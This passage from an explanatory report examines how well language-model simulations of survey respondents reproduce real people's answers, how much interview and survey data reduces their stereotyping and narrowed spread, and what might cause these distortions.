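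### How much richer information helps

Park and colleagues measured eight distortions in simulations built from demographics, then tested how much interviews and survey answers reduced each one. The last column shows the share of the gap between the demographic simulations and real people that these data closed.

| Distortion | Demographics | Interviews and surveys | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
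| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between answer distributions, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of all variation along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
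| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Tendency toward the choice that earns most | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median reduction was 53.5%. The fourth, fifth and sixth rows show that simulated opinions are too consistent with one another. Real people's attitudes are only loosely related to their ideology, but a model told that someone is conservative tends to give them conservative views on nearly everything. Giving the model more information about the person weakened this pattern, but the correlation with ideology was still about one and a half times as strong as in real people.

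An open model fine-tuned on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions closed a median of 69.3% of the gaps. The same training with only demographics as input closed 28%, so most of the improvement depended on detailed information about each person.

Park and colleagues also repeated two of Peng and colleagues' tests. Simulations based on demographics matched a generic simulation's answers 75% of the time and the person's answers 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time. These simulations also agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with a prediction from demographics. Models can therefore avoid insufficient individuation and stereotyping, at least when their information is as closely related to the questions as it was in this study.

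### Possible causes

Predicting each person's most likely answer could produce both narrow spread and stereotyping. Suppose 70% of liberals and 30% of conservatives support a policy, and a model knows only each person's ideology. The model is most accurate if it predicts support for every liberal and opposition for every conservative, which is right 70% of the time. Everyone within a group then gives the same answer, and the difference between the groups grows from 40 points to 100. These are the two patterns Pew found. Drawing answers at random in each group's actual proportions would restore the 40-point difference, but only 58% of the individual predictions would be right.

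The same mechanism could explain some of the twins' apparent knowledge. If about half of people know what a fee is for and the rest split among three wrong definitions, the correct definition is the most likely answer for almost everyone. The mechanism could also explain why nearly all the twins in one of Peng and colleagues' studies reported that their father's education ended with high school.

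Predicting averages doesn't so easily explain the exaggerated effect of ideology on support for regulation. If a model predicted the average rating at each level of ideology, its ratings would be less spread out, but the difference between liberals and conservatives would stay the same. To double that difference, the model must either overestimate how much ideology matters or favor answers closer to the ends of the scale.

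Post-training could make the narrowing worse. In this stage, developers train a text-predicting model further to give answers that people or automated graders prefer. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 60% before this training and 95% afterward. Its most likely answer is still "agree", but if we draw answers for 100 simulated people, about 95 will agree instead of 60. Training that rewards correct, polite and moderate answers could also make it harder for a model to imitate someone who is uninformed or has extreme views.

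The evidence for post-training as a cause is indirect. Peng and colleagues speculate that it is one possible source of ideological bias, along with the training text and the model's standing instructions. In the Lithuanian survey, newer models gave less varied answers than older ones. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed little narrowing with demographic personas, while the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 had only 70% of the human spread. These models differ in many ways besides post-training, so neither comparison isolates its effect. The studies also didn't isolate the effect of choosing the most likely answer.

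Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether better prompting would close the gap between models' answers and human data. They instructed models to avoid typical biases and, separately, showed them real people's answers as examples. Neither closed the gap, so poor prompting is unlikely to be the whole cause. They also found that models could recite at most 4.7% of the survey's questions word for word, and that this was unrelated to how realistic their answers were.

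Missing information is the best-supported cause, because seven of the eight distortions shrank when Park and colleagues changed only the information the model was given about each person. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the personas may not have contained enough information for much better predictions. Even a machine-learning model that used everyone's full survey record and was trained on up to 650 other participants' answers to the same question had an average correlation below 0.29.
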